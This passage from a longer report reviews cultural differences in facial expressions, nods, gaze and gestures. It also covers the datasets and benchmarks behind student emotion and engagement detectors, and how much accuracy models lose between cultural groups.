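Tiam-Lee and Sumi (2018), in *A comparison of Filipino and Japanese facial expressions and hand gestures*, compared the faces of students solving programming exercises with the engagement and confusion the students reported. They describe widened eyes and sucked-in lips as among the frequent movements. Widened eyes are also the cue that British and Chinese observers read most differently in Nölle's experiment, so annotators from different countries could disagree about a movement that students often make. Tiam-Lee and Sumi also showed that a model can predict both states from facial expressions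 combined with typing, though much of its accuracy may come from the typing data.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Okur's team had Turkish and American annotators label only Turkish students. If American experts also called most American students satisfied, their labels for the Turkish students would reflect a general habit rather than trouble reading Turkish faces. A better experiment would have Turkish and American students follow the same lessons on the same program, and have annotators from both countries label both groups. The annotators would be of similar age and have the same training. They would judge each recording once from the face alone and once with the student's screen visible, because a Turkish expert's advantage might come from knowing Turkish lessons.

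The researchers would also need evidence of the students' states that doesn't come from watching them. They could ask students at intervals what they were feeling, much as Cowen and colleagues asked their viewers after each video. Some students would hide their confusion in these reports too, so the researchers could also plant contradictions in a few lessons. A leading theory of learning holds that people become confused when new information conflicts with what they know. The researchers could then check whether students reported confusion at those points and whether they got the next question wrong.

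If each group of annotators matched the reports of its own country's students better, even after researchers adjusted for how strongly students in each country move their faces, that would be evidence that people read learning-related states differently across cultures. If both groups did equally well with all the students, the disagreement in Okur's study probably came from age, training or the loose definition of "satisfied". If neither group could match the students' reports from the face alone, hiring local annotators would do little to improve a tutor that relies on a camera.

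Such an experiment should record many students briefly, because 14 hours of video from ten teenagers covers only ten people. With a few more groups of annotators, it could also show how culturally close annotators need to be to the students. Okur and colleagues ask whether a Canadian could reliably label American students, whether a New Yorker could label a Texan, and how many years abroad would be enough. So far, the only evidence is anecdotes about observers who learned to agree with local colleagues after living in a country for several years.

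## Nods, gaze and hand gestures across cultures

People who move abroad also have to learn the local gestures. Even the strongest supporters of shared facial expressions don't claim that a thumbs-up means the same thing everywhere, because its meaning, like a word's, depends on what a community has agreed. Gestures with a conventional meaning that could be put into words are called emblems. *Decoding Psychological States Through Movement* (2026) adds that emblems can spread between cultures as people copy them.

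Gestures therefore pose a different problem from faces. Researchers can argue about whether the Trobriand or the Spanish reading of a gasping face is more basic, but the Turkish and Argentine readings of the OK sign are each correct in their own country. Software can interpret the sign only if it has information about where the sign is being used.

Illustrators are gestures that accompany speech, such as pointing at a diagram while explaining it, and they seem to vary less between cultures than emblems do. The signals listeners make while someone else is talking, most often nods, are not emblems either. A student who types to a tutor has little reason to make any of these movements, but one listening to a spoken explanation may well nod.

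### Counting what gestures mean

*Gestures: Their Origins and Distribution* (1979), by Desmond Morris, Peter Collett and colleagues, is the classic survey of emblems. They showed drawings of twenty gestures to 1,200 people in forty places, mostly in Europe and around the Mediterranean, and asked what each gesture meant locally. A ring made with the thumb and forefinger meant "good" in much of Europe, "zero" or "worthless" to many people in France, and a sexual insult in parts of the eastern Mediterranean. Most people who used the thumbs-up took it as approval, and few reported it as an insult.

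Much popular advice about gestures has no such count behind it. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) checked some of it with people from the regions concerned. Their dataset, MC-SIGNS, covers 25 gestures and 85 countries, but only 288 of the 2,125 possible gesture-country pairs. They began with 181 pairs that travel advice, etiquette guides and anthropological studies described as offensive, then added the United States and Canada for comparison. They also asked two language models to name countries where gestures that offend Americans are acceptable, and many of the suggestions were wrong. About five annotators judged each pair.

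| Gesture | Country | Meaning given | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK sign | Turkey | Homophobic symbol | 5 of 5 hateful |
| OK sign | Argentina | Agreement | 5 of 5 not offensive |
| Horns | Brazil | Infidelity | 4 of 5 offensive |
| Horns | United States | "Rock on" | 5 of 5 not offensive |
| Showing the sole of the foot | Egypt | Lack of respect | 4 of 5 rude |
| Showing the sole of the foot | United States | Laziness or relaxing | 5 of 5 rude |

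The annotators thought that showing the soles of the feet, which guidebooks often warn travellers to Arab countries about, was at least as rude in the United States.

MC-SIGNS probably overstates how often gestures offend, because its instructions asked annotators to consider whether a gesture could offend anyone in the country, including their grandparents' generation, or had ever been offensive there. Yerukola and colleagues also recruited annotators by region, so someone from a neighbouring country may have judged a gesture's meaning in Iran or Vietnam. Agreement among the annotators was 0.39 (Krippendorff's alpha), roughly the level at which the American and Turkish experts agreed about the Turkish students.

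### Yes, no and "I'm listening"

Head movements matter more to a tutoring program than rude hand signs, because it could easily take a nod to mean "I understand". In 1972 the linguist Roman Jakobson described how Bulgarians traditionally turn the head from side to side for yes and throw it back for no. To a foreigner, the return to upright can look like a nod. Morris and colleagues also found the backward toss for no in Greece and southern Italy.

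Knowing the student's country wouldn't fully solve the problem. Jakobson reports that Russian soldiers in Bulgaria in the 1870s learned the local movements easily, but Bulgarians then couldn't tell whether a given Russian was using the Russian system or the Bulgarian one. A Bulgarian student using foreign software might switch systems in the same way.

The Indian head wobble, a quick tilt from side to side, is much less well documented. Travel writers translate it as "yes", "perhaps" or "I'm following you", and no survey like Morris's shows which meaning is common where. A developer who programmed a tutor to treat it as "yes" would be relying on anecdote.

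The evidence on Japanese nodding is firmer. The linguist Senko Maynard recorded casual conversations in the 1980s and found that Japanese pairs nodded several times as often as American pairs. Many of these nods encourage the speaker to go on and don't necessarily mean that the listener agrees or has even understood. Developers can learn something about such signals from the NoXi+J collection of recorded conversations, which includes Japanese speakers.

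Frequent nodding makes each nod less informative. Suppose one student nods during 60% of the explanations she follows and 20% of those she doesn't, while another nods during 90% and 80%. If each follows half of the explanations, a nod means the first student has understood 75% of the time, but the second only 53% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why a tutor would need to learn how often a student nods when she is lost, as well as how often she nods overall. Mangalam conceded that EverTutor Live still had to work on the "fake nod", which may often be ordinary politeness.

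### Eye contact

Many engagement detectors treat looking at the screen or the teacher as a sign of attention, but norms about where to look differ across cultures, as the meaning of a nod does.

Akechi, Senju and colleagues (2013), in *Attention to Eye Contact in the West and East*, seated 20 Finnish and 20 Japanese students opposite a woman from their own country, behind a window that could switch from opaque to clear. She kept a neutral expression and looked straight at the student, looked to one side or closed her eyes. Heart rate tends to slow briefly when something captures attention, and in both countries it slowed more for a direct gaze than for an averted one. When the students controlled the window themselves, they kept it open for less time when the woman was looking at them (an average of 5.8 seconds, against 6.7), and the researchers detected no difference between the Finns and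 the Japanese.

The students' judgements did differ. On seven-point scales, the Japanese rated the woman 1.35 points angrier when she looked at them than when her eyes were closed, while the Finns rated her only 0.40 points angrier. The Japanese also found her 1.85 points less approachable when she looked at them, while the Finns found her 0.60 points more approachable. Only two women posed in each country, so their faces may have affected the ratings, although comparing each woman with herself reduces that risk. If the result holds more widely, a Japanese student may pay just as much attention to an on-screen teacher who looks straight into the camera, but think the teacher stern.

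Akechi and colleagues describe avoiding eye contact as a sign of respect in Japan, and cite earlier studies that fit this. People in Britain and Italy rated looking the other person in the eye as a more important rule of conversation than people in Japan and Hong Kong did, and Japanese managers made less eye contact than American managers in business negotiations. However, Haensel, Smith and Senju (2022), in *Cultural differences in mutual gaze during face-to-face interactions*, point out that the support for gaze avoidance in East Asia comes mainly from self-reports and video recordings, neither of which shows exactly where a person is looking.

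Results from eye-tracking glasses are less clear-cut. In *Culture modulates face scanning during dyadic social interactions*, Haensel, Danvers and colleagues (2020) fitted the glasses to 27 Japanese and 29 British or Irish adults, who each introduced themselves to a local research assistant and then played a storytelling game. The table gives the median share of time they spent looking at the assistant's face.

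| Situation | Japanese | British and Irish |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions, while speaking | 44% | 64% |
| Introductions, while listening | 84% | 91% |
| Storytelling, while speaking | 31% | 40% |
| Storytelling, while listening | 81% | 80% |

The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The Japanese participants looked less at the face while speaking, but the study was too small to show whether that gap is real. Speaking had a much larger effect than culture. A detector that required people to look at their partner at least half the time would have classified the typical Japanese speaker as inattentive in both tasks and the typical British or Irish speaker as inattentive in one.

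When the Japanese participants did look at the face, they spent more of that time on its upper half. While listening, they looked especially at the area between the eyes, which might let a person seem attentive without quite meeting the other's gaze.

The evidence that some pupils lower their eyes out of respect is weaker than people make it sound. *Variations in the Appearance and Interpretation of Interpersonal Eye Contact*, a 2024 review of research worldwide, found no standard pattern of eye contact. Many of the studies it covers don't report their participants' nationality, culture or religion, and most comparisons between populations are between white and Asian people or between men and women. Some pupils probably look down to show respect, but we can't tell from this research how many do, or whether they would do it in front of a computer.

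### Where observers look in a face

In *Culture Shapes How We Look at Faces*, Blais, Jack and colleagues (2008) tracked the eye movements of 14 white Western and 14 East Asian observers at the University of Glasgow. The East Asians were Chinese and Japanese students who had been in Britain for about a week. Everyone memorised photographs of faces, picked them out later and sorted faces by race. The Westerners looked mostly at the eyes and partly at the mouth, while the East Asians looked more at the nose, which seems at first to support the idea that East Asians avoid the eyes. Both groups kept to their pattern whichever race of face they saw, and they recognised faces about equally well overall.

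Blais and colleagues suggest two explanations. East Asians may find it rude to stare at the eyes, or they may take in the whole face at once from its centre. Later work makes politeness seem less likely to be the full explanation. According to the 2020 review *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?*, Jack's group found that East Asian observers looked mostly at the eyes when identifying emotions. In an experiment reported by Senju, Vernetti and colleagues in *Cultural background modulates how we look at other persons’ gaze* (2013), Japanese adults watching animated faces looked mainly at the eyes, while British adults looked more at the mouth. A follow-up to the Glasgow study, *Putting Culture Under the ‘Spotlight’ Reveals Universal Information Use for Face Recognition*, again found Westerners looking at the eyes and East Asians at the nose, but concluded that both groups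 use the same information to recognise a face.

Where people look therefore depends on the task and on whether the face moves, so a single "East Asian" gaze pattern would be a poor basis for software. Gaze may matter more for the people who label training data. *Older adults have difficulty decoding emotions from the eyes* (Low, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports on tests of 217 people in New Zealand and Singapore. The Singaporeans identified emotions as well as the New Zealanders when they saw only the eyes, but less well when they saw only the mouth or the full face. Annotators in the two countries might therefore agree about a lowered brow but disagree about a slight smile.

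### Looking away to think

Gaze also misleads detectors because people often look away from a face when they have to think hard, which has little to do with manners. *Gaze aversion as a cognitive load management strategy in autism spectrum disorder* reports that participants with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, and typically developing participants behaved alike when an experimenter asked them questions. They looked away from the experimenter 23% of the time while listening, 21% while speaking and 83% while working out an answer.

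At those rates, a student who spends four minutes listening to a tutor, four minutes thinking and two minutes speaking would look away for about 4.7 minutes, 3.3 of them while thinking. A detector that counted looking away as inattention would mark her down mostly for thinking. Students may look away less from a screen than from a person, especially if the problem is on the screen, so the exact figures won't apply to an on-screen tutor.

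Culture could affect how often a detector mistakes thinking for distraction. Akechi and colleagues cite studies in which Japanese participants made less eye contact than Canadians and Trinidadians while thinking of answers. A detector with one threshold for everyone might then make this mistake more often with Japanese students.

### How AI models read gestures

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, could in principle identify what a gesture means in a given country. Yerukola and colleagues tested several on MC-SIGNS by giving them a picture of a gesture, naming a country and asking how offensive the gesture was there.

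GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, identified 87% of the offensive gestures but recognized only 42% of the harmless ones as harmless. If 5 of every 100 student gestures were offensive, a model with those rates would catch about 4 and wrongly flag about 55 of the other 95. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a smaller model from Meta, was right 65% of the time for the United States and 48% for other countries.

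Yerukola and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that every model was biased towards American contexts. On gestures that are harmless in the United States and offensive elsewhere, GPT-4o was right about the other country 87% of the time and about the United States only 30% of the time. It seems to have called most of these gestures offensive wherever they occurred. The two strongest vision-language models did best in Central America, Northern Europe and Western Africa, so the scores don't follow a simple division between Western and non-Western regions either.

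The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether they could use a pictured gesture for its American purpose in another country, such as wishing someone luck in Vietnam, GPT-4o got 83% of the cases wrong, usually by approving a gesture that annotators had called offensive there. Yet the same model was overcautious when asked directly about offence. Phi-3-Vision, a small Microsoft model, got only 13% wrong, but the test appears to count errors only where the gesture is offensive, so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score.

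*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), a harder test by some of the same researchers, contains 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, each pair differing in one detail that matters locally. In one Japanese pair, a guest gives a plate decorated with either three fish, which is neutral, or four, which is offensive because the word for four sounds like the word for death. The model has to classify each image as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral, and gets credit only if both answers are right. Guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

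The best of the 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3% of the pairs right, and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%. Models did worst on South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and better on Western Europe, Argentina and Brazil. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5.2 rose to 45.3%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in detecting the relevant detail, but even when given that detail in words, the model often misinterpreted its local meaning.

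Yerukola and colleagues raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 14.9% to 27.7% by training it on 64,000 generated images with explanations. The model improved significantly on gestures and body language. Its largest gains were in the three regions where models had been weakest, although its score for Argentina fell. Only 7% of the test images were real photographs, and the leading models did worst on those, which is discouraging for a tutor that depends on a webcam. The test also covers dining, gifts and festivals, so its overall scores don't measure gesture reading alone. Newer models have come out since.

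A model's score also depends on how the test presents the choices. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell what people in culturally varied scenes were thinking or feeling, with gestures among the clues. The best model scored 94%, but the researchers warn that models tend to choose positive descriptions and may not be relying on the image. A tutor with that bias would probably misread a polite, confused student as content.

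### Gestures inside tutors

None of these tests used students, and studies of tutors have produced very little evidence on gestures. MathBuddy doesn't use gestures. Okur's camera detectors tracked head movement and posture, but the results don't show what any particular movement contributed. Tiam-Lee and Sumi's comparison of Filipino and Japanese students covered hand gestures as well as faces.

The closest classroom study, *How Teachers' Gestural Culture Influences Japanese Students' Emotions* (Nishi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), examined teachers' gestures. It used 302 short clips from lessons that five Japanese and four native English-speaking instructors gave at a Japanese university. Software measured how far, how fast and how rhythmically the teachers moved their hands. Four Japanese women aged 20 to 23 watched the clips without sound and imagined whether the gestures would have made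 them feel positive or negative as students.

Nishi and colleagues report that the two groups of teachers gestured differently, that the observers reacted differently to each group, and that a model could predict those reactions from the teachers' movements, facial expressions and backgrounds. This could be useful to a company designing an animated tutor for Japan. But the researchers didn't measure the reactions of the students in the room. When the four observers split evenly, the label came from a program trained on the clips where most of them agreed, so some of the reactions that the model learned to predict were another model's output.

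## Who is in the data that student emotion detectors learn from

Nishi and colleagues' model could learn about Japanese students only from the reactions of four women. Detectors that read students' faces also depend on who appears in the training pictures and who labels them. Filming and labelling thousands of new students is expensive, so developers often download a collection that other researchers have labelled. The table describes five general collections and four collections of people watching lessons or other videos.

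| Dataset | Size | People shown | Source of the expressions | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | 593 short films, 327 with an emotion label | 123 adults, from a group aged 18–50 and 81% Euro-American | Posed on instruction | Trained coders of facial movement |
| FER2013 | 35,887 pictures | People on the web, over half white | Google image search | Search words, then human checkers |
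| AffectNet | 450,000 hand-labelled pictures | People on the web, about two-thirds white | Three search engines, six languages | 12 annotators in Denver, usually one per picture |
| RAF-DB | 29,672 pictures | People on Flickr, 77% white | Flickr image search | 315 annotators, about 40 per picture |
| DFEW | 16,372 clips | Actors in over 1,500 films | Acted | 12 annotators from a Chinese crowdsourcing firm, ten per clip |
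| DAiSEE | 9,068 ten-second clips | 112 students aged 18–30, all Asian, 80 of them men | Watching two videos | Online crowd workers, screened against psychologists |
| EngageWild | 195 five-minute videos | 78 people aged 19–27, 53 of them men | Watching educational videos | Five annotators, with the sound off |
| EngageNet | About 11,300 clips | 127 people aged 18–37 | Using a learning website | Three experts per clip |
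| DREAMS | 781 usable 40-second clips | 32 people | Watching varied videos | The participants themselves |

### Large collections with narrow contents

CK+ is the narrowest of the general sets. *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* (Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, 2010) describes how an experimenter asked adults to perform 23 facial displays. Coders then applied fixed rules to the action units (coded facial movements). An angry face, for example, had to have tightened and pressed lips (units 23 and 24). Of the 593 films, 266 fitted no emotion's rules and got no emotion label. A detector trained on the labelled films learns textbook expressions performed by adults.

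CK+ also contains 122 unprompted smiles that people gave the experimenter between tasks. Groups of viewers judged 23 of them polite, 19 amused and 11 embarrassed or nervous, and mostly couldn't agree on the rest. The seven emotion labels on the posed films don't make these distinctions.

Pictures from the web are more varied, but how researchers find them matters. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013) reports that the FER2013 dataset was built from Google searches for words such as "blissful" and "enraged". Each picture's label came from the search word, and human checkers then rejected pictures that didn't fit.

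Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) built AffectNet by searching for faces with 1,250 phrases in English, Spanish, Portuguese, German, Arabic and Farsi, but none in Chinese, Hindi or Indonesian. Searches for sadness returned more faces that annotators called happy (27%) than sad (16%). Mollahosseini and colleagues think people prefer to publish pictures of themselves looking positive. If so, display rules had already affected the collection before anyone labelled it.

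AffectNet's pictures come without information on race, so *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023) used software to estimate it and classed 67% of the faces as European American. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) audited AffectNet, FER2013, RAF-DB and a fourth web collection, and found that white people made up more than half of each. RAF-DB has this imbalance even though Li, Deng and Du, who introduced it in *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild* (2017), worked in Beijing. Only 15% of the people in it are Asian, according to *THIN* (2020).

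Teenagers like fifteen-year-old Ayu are also scarce in the data. Microsoft's face software estimated that 3.9% of the people in a large AffectNet sample were aged 10 to 19. Such estimates are rough, because the same software classed nearly 11% as under ten, while the 2025 audit put the share under 16 at less than 5%.

AffectNet's categories are also a problem for tutors, because its annotators had to put bored, confused and focused faces in a single category, "None", along with sleepy, ashamed and seductive ones. When two people labeled the same pictures, they agreed on 60.7% of them. But when one chose "None", the other did so only 9.6% of the time, and more often chose neutral (22.6%), anger (16.9%) or sadness (14.5%). A network trained on AffectNet could therefore learn to label some confused students as angry, because an annotator in Denver thought a confused face looked angry. Collecting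 more pictures in the same way wouldn't correct this.

The moving faces in DFEW belong to actors. Jiang, Zong and colleagues (2020) argue in *DFEW* that films mimic real life, so actors' faces can stand in for everyday ones. That is doubtful for students, because an actor has to make an emotion clear to an audience, unlike a student alone at a computer. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that cultural mismatch can affect labelling, but they hired all twelve annotators through one Chinese firm to judge films from around the world. *OpenAHBU* (2026), a face-analysis toolkit, still relies on DFEW for moving expressions, along with two other sets drawn from films, television and online video.

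### Datasets of students

Datasets of students come closer to what a tutor encounters. For the *DAiSEE* dataset, Gupta, D'Cunha and colleagues (2016) filmed students watching one educational and one recreational video, and asked crowd workers to rate the students' boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration. Such a dataset was needed because existing software could misread students. When the researchers ran Affdex, a commercial emotion program, on their recordings, it rated some students as attentive while their eyes were closed or they were looking away.

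The crowd workers often made mistakes. Gupta and colleagues had psychologists label a sample of the clips and discarded the votes of workers who disagreed too much with the psychologists. More than a quarter of the clips then had too few votes to be kept. The final labels matched the psychologists' for 70% of the sample.

Later papers overstate how representative DAiSEE is. *ViBED-Net* (2025) calls it suitable for models that generalise to real-world conditions, and *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (2025) credits it with "demographic balance". The lighting, rooms and head positions do vary, which is what researchers usually mean by "in the wild", but 71% of the students are men, all are Asian and none is under 18.

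Newer datasets improve on some of these points. In DREAMS, participants rate their own engagement every 40 seconds, so the labels don't depend on an observer's idea of an attentive face. *EduGage* (2026) also collects repeated self-reports while people watch lessons, but its participants are adults in a laboratory who are offered a bonus for good quiz scores. PAFE, described in *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025), records attention during an online lecture but has only 15 students.

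Datasets in this field often include few students. In Khan and colleagues' table of student datasets, 29 of the 30 give a number of students, and 16 of those had thirty or fewer. Only four list ages entirely within secondary school, and many list no ages.

### What counts as engaged

*Prediction and Localization of Student Engagement in the Wild* (Kaur, Mustafa and colleagues, 2018) describes EngageWild, a collection whose annotators used a four-level scale. The scale treats frequently looking away from the screen as a sign of complete disengagement, so a student who spends several minutes working out an equation on paper would score close to zero. Another collection in Khan and colleagues' table treats looking at paper as a separate category, and 72% of its images belong there.

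Suppose a student stares at the screen while thinking about lunch. Kaur and colleagues describe a student at the highest level of engagement as "glued to the screen", so he would score well. Another dataset defines engagement as the absence of mind-wandering, so he would count as not engaged. In DREAMS, he would rate his own engagement.

The scales also differ between datasets. Khan and colleagues found two to six levels of engagement, and labels that covered anything from a single image to half an hour. DAiSEE has four levels and no neutral option, because in early trials crowd workers often chose "neutral" when they were unsure. The names of the states can also be confused. *ViBED-Net* lists DAiSEE's fourth state as "excited", although Gupta and colleagues' workers rated frustration.

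These differences make it hard to build a more diverse dataset by combining existing ones. If a developer merged a Turkish set labelled "on-task" or "off-task" with DAiSEE, the network might treat a difference in labelling as a difference between the students. *PriorNet* (2026), which tests an engagement detector on DAiSEE, EngageNet, DREAMS and PAFE, keeps each set's own task instead of combining them into one. That is sensible, but it means scores on different sets can't be compared directly.

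### Why a high score says little about a new school

Researchers usually train the network on part of a dataset and report its accuracy on the rest. This shows whether the network has learned something beyond the individual pictures it trained on. But the test pictures come from the same cameras and the same kinds of people, and the same annotators labeled them. A new school would differ in most of these respects.

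*A Real-Time Deep Learning Framework for Classroom Facial Expression Recognition* (Nand, Shaikh Ali and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for showing teachers their students' emotions during lessons. The researchers trained and tested it on CK+ alone. The network's headline accuracy of 99.34% is for the pictures it trained on, but it scored 90% on 292 held-out pictures. They wrongly describe CK+ as surveillance-camera footage, and they assume that culture doesn't influence emotions.

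Even the 90% is probably too high, because the set almost certainly contains three frames from each film, and these may look nearly identical. Nand and colleagues used 981 pictures, exactly three times the 327 labelled films in CK+. The number of held-out pictures for each emotion also fits. For example, CK+ has 83 films of surprise, which would give 249 pictures, and 30% of that is about 75. Nand and colleagues tested 74.

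If the researchers assigned pictures at random, about 91% of the held-out pictures had another frame from the same film in the training data. The network could then succeed by recognising a person it had already seen making the same face. Lucey and colleagues had recommended testing on one person at a time after training on everyone else, but Nand and colleagues don't mention separating people between training and testing. *An Empirical Study of Handcrafted Feature Learning and Convolutional Neural Networks* (July 2026) may have the same problem, since it also uses about 980 CK+ pictures.

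Separating people would not make CK+ resemble a classroom, because its makers had already removed the unclear faces, and a webcam tutor can't choose its pictures this way. Researchers filter other datasets too. In DFEW, Jiang and colleagues gave a single emotion label only to clips on which more than six of ten annotators agreed, which excluded 26% of the clips. Researchers using RAF-DB usually keep only the half of its pictures that show one basic emotion.

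Uneven labels can also inflate a score, as they did for boredom in Okur's study. Gupta and colleagues report 94.6% accuracy at separating engaged from disengaged students in DAiSEE, but crowd workers rated engagement high or very high in 94.3% of the clips. For frustration, the best model scored 79.1%, and always answering "very low" would score about 77% if the test clips had the same mix as the whole set. A program that relied on these proportions would make more errors in a school with more bored students.

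Zhang and Leong (2026), in *Validating emotion-driven multimodal AI for STEM vocational education*, tested their system more carefully. It teaches programming and adjusts to the student's face, voice and behaviour. In the study, 300 students at three vocational colleges in eastern China used it for 45 minutes. The researchers trained the face model first on FER2013 and then on expressions they had collected from students in pilot studies. It scored 72.1% on held-out FER2013 pictures, while human accuracy on that dataset is about 65%. The model may have scored higher partly because it learned patterns in how the search engine and checkers labelled the pictures, so the result doesn't necessarily mean it reads faces better than people do.

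Two human coders labelled a sample of 500 face images and 100 sound clips from the colleges without seeing the system's answers. The system's labels matched theirs 85% of the time. This is some evidence that the system works as intended with these students, but the coders, like the system, judged emotions from outward signs and used the same seven categories.

The system has to infer frustration from signs of anger or sadness, and it makes the questions easier if the student has also answered several in a row incorrectly. Checking answers is a sensible safeguard, but a student who smiles when lost might never get the easier questions. One student complained that the system labeled them unhappy whenever they wore a mask. The voice model had learned from 42 people acting out emotions, so neither part of the system was first trained on students. Zhang and Leong's 85% is also weak evidence of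 how well the system would work at colleges elsewhere, where the students and the people judging them would be different.

### What the records leave out

Nobody can check how well many of the datasets represent a particular culture. Gupta and colleagues give their students' race as Asian and name no country, although several of the researchers worked at Indian institutes. Kaur and colleagues describe their participants by age and sex only. Khan and colleagues urge researchers to take ethnicity into account, but their table of participants has no column for ethnicity or country.

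Information about annotators is even harder to find. DAiSEE's labels came from 1,690 crowd workers, and Gupta and colleagues don't report where those workers lived. Their location matters because Turkish and American experts often disagreed about which Turkish students were bored. If most of DAiSEE's workers lived outside Asia, its labels would reflect how outsiders see Asian students.

Companies that sell tutors seldom disclose their training data, so a school that wants to know whether students like its own were included has to ask the company. If the company started from pictures collected on the web, it may not know either.

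## How much accuracy models lose between cultural groups

A school that finds out whose faces a tutor learned from still needs to know how much that affects the tutor's accuracy. Researchers estimate this by measuring the transfer gap, the accuracy a model loses on a group or dataset that was missing from its training. They train a model on one group, test it on another and compare its accuracy on the two. The difference is hard to interpret because two collections of faces usually differ in more than culture.

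### Swedish and Japanese faces

Inagaki, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions*, used photographs of sixty people from a Swedish collection and sixty from a Japanese one. Each person had posed a neutral face and the six basic emotions. The researchers started with AlexNet, a network already trained to classify pictures of objects, and retrained only its last three layers to classify the seven expressions. They trained forty networks per country. For each network, they divided the people at random, using forty for training and twelve others for testing.

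| Networks trained on | Accuracy on Swedish faces | Accuracy on Japanese faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish faces | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Japanese faces | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Guessing among seven expressions would give an accuracy of 0.14, so a fairer measure is the share of accuracy above 0.14 that remained after the swap. The Swedish-trained networks kept about 44%, or (0.41 − 0.14) ÷ (0.76 − 0.14), and the Japanese-trained networks kept about 59%, or (0.50 − 0.14) ÷ (0.75 − 0.14).

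Accuracy fell more for some emotions than for others. The Swedish-trained networks often labeled neutral and angry Japanese faces as sad. They used the labels "happy" and "angry" so rarely that their accuracy on those two expressions was no better than chance, and sometimes worse. The Japanese-trained networks seldom labeled any Swedish face as sad, so they did badly on the sad ones. A tutor built on the Swedish-trained networks might therefore mistake a Japanese student's neutral face for a sad one and offer encouragement.

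To find out which movements the networks relied on, the researchers generated an artificial face, varied twenty action units one at a time, and correlated the responses of the two sets of networks. A correlation of 1 would mean the same pattern of responses. The patterns were most alike for happiness (0.71) and surprise (0.69), less alike for disgust (0.49), fear (0.39) and the neutral face (0.25), and nearly unrelated for sadness (0.18) and anger (0.12). Both sets treated a lowered brow as a sign of anger, but pushing the lips forward into a funnel counted towards anger for the Swedish-trained networks and against it for the Japanese-trained ones.

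These patterns partly predicted the mistakes. The more one country's pattern for an expression resembled the other country's pattern for a different one, the more often the networks confused the two (correlations of 0.59 and 0.49, depending on the direction of the swap). Happiness doesn't fit this explanation, because its patterns matched best, yet the Swedish-trained networks hardly ever called a Japanese face happy. Perhaps the Japanese smiles were weaker, in which case the kind of rescaling Cowen and colleagues used might have helped the networks recognize some of them.

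The errors on neutral faces are also hard to attribute to differences in expressing emotion, since a neutral face isn't meant to express any. People in the two countries may hold a neutral pose differently. But the networks might also have misclassified neutral faces as expressive because of unfamiliar face shapes or the lighting.

### Culture or laboratory

Inagaki and colleagues conclude, with good reason, that their results reflect cultural differences in expressing emotion and not just differences between two databases. They converted every picture to grey, gave all the faces the same average brightness and contrast, and masked the background. Observers in earlier studies had rated the expressions in both databases as moderately intense. Adding the remaining people in each database hardly changed the networks' responses to the action units.

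The conclusion is still too strong. Equal average brightness doesn't remove shadows or differences between lenses, and none of these steps corrects for differences in the photographers' instructions. If one team tells posers which muscles to move and another asks them to remember a sad event, the two sets of sad faces will contain different action units even if all the posers share a culture. The intensity ratings came from separate studies with different scales, so they can't show that the two groups moved their faces equally strongly.

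In *Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents*, Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues (2025) compared the same Swedish collection with an older Japanese one that shows ten women. They note that the two differ in resolution, lighting and how researchers elicited the expressions, so they treat the collections as stand-ins for two cultures. In their simulation, small classifiers were trained and tested on the same group of faces. By the end of training, they averaged about 0.70 on the Swedish faces and 0.58 on the Japanese ones (F1 scores averaged over the emotions). A group can thus get a lower score even when the classifiers were trained on that group's faces.

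When Freire-Obregón and colleagues blurred the pictures, scores on the Japanese faces fell more abruptly at medium blur, while those on the Swedish faces declined more steadily. In their abstract, they report better performance on the Japanese faces at low blur, but this conflicts with the figures at the end of training, so the size of the gap on sharp pictures is uncertain. Blur still matters for tutors, because a gap measured on studio portraits may differ on a cheap webcam.

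Accuracy can differ greatly between picture collections even when the cultural difference is much smaller. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* compares models on four collections, all made in Europe or North America. The models averaged about 74% on two collections of easy, controlled pictures, roughly 45% on a third and 36% on the fourth. These figures reflect how hard each collection is for models in general, so they don't strictly measure the accuracy a model loses when it is trained on one collection and tested on another. But the spread between the easiest and hardest collections is about as large as the drop in accuracy when the Swedish-trained networks were tested on Japanese faces.

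In a better experiment, researchers would film Swedish and Japanese people with the same camera, lights and instructions, and annotators from both countries would label every picture. The researchers could then train a network on each combination of faces and labels. If a network trained on Swedish faces failed on Japanese faces under both sets of labels, the faces themselves would differ. If it failed only when the annotators changed, the difference would be in how the annotators labelled the faces.

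The experiment would also need a second Swedish collection from another laboratory. Inagaki and colleagues had no such control, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the Swedish-trained networks scored 0.76 on the collection they were trained on, 0.58 on the second Swedish collection and 0.41 on the Japanese one. Changing laboratories would then account for 0.18 of the 0.35 drop, leaving at most 0.17 for all differences between Swedish and Japanese faces. Filming people of Japanese descent who grew up in Sweden would help divide that remainder. If a network did as badly on them as on people from Japan, the cause would probably be the shape of their faces more than their habits of expression.

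### Experts explaining things to novices

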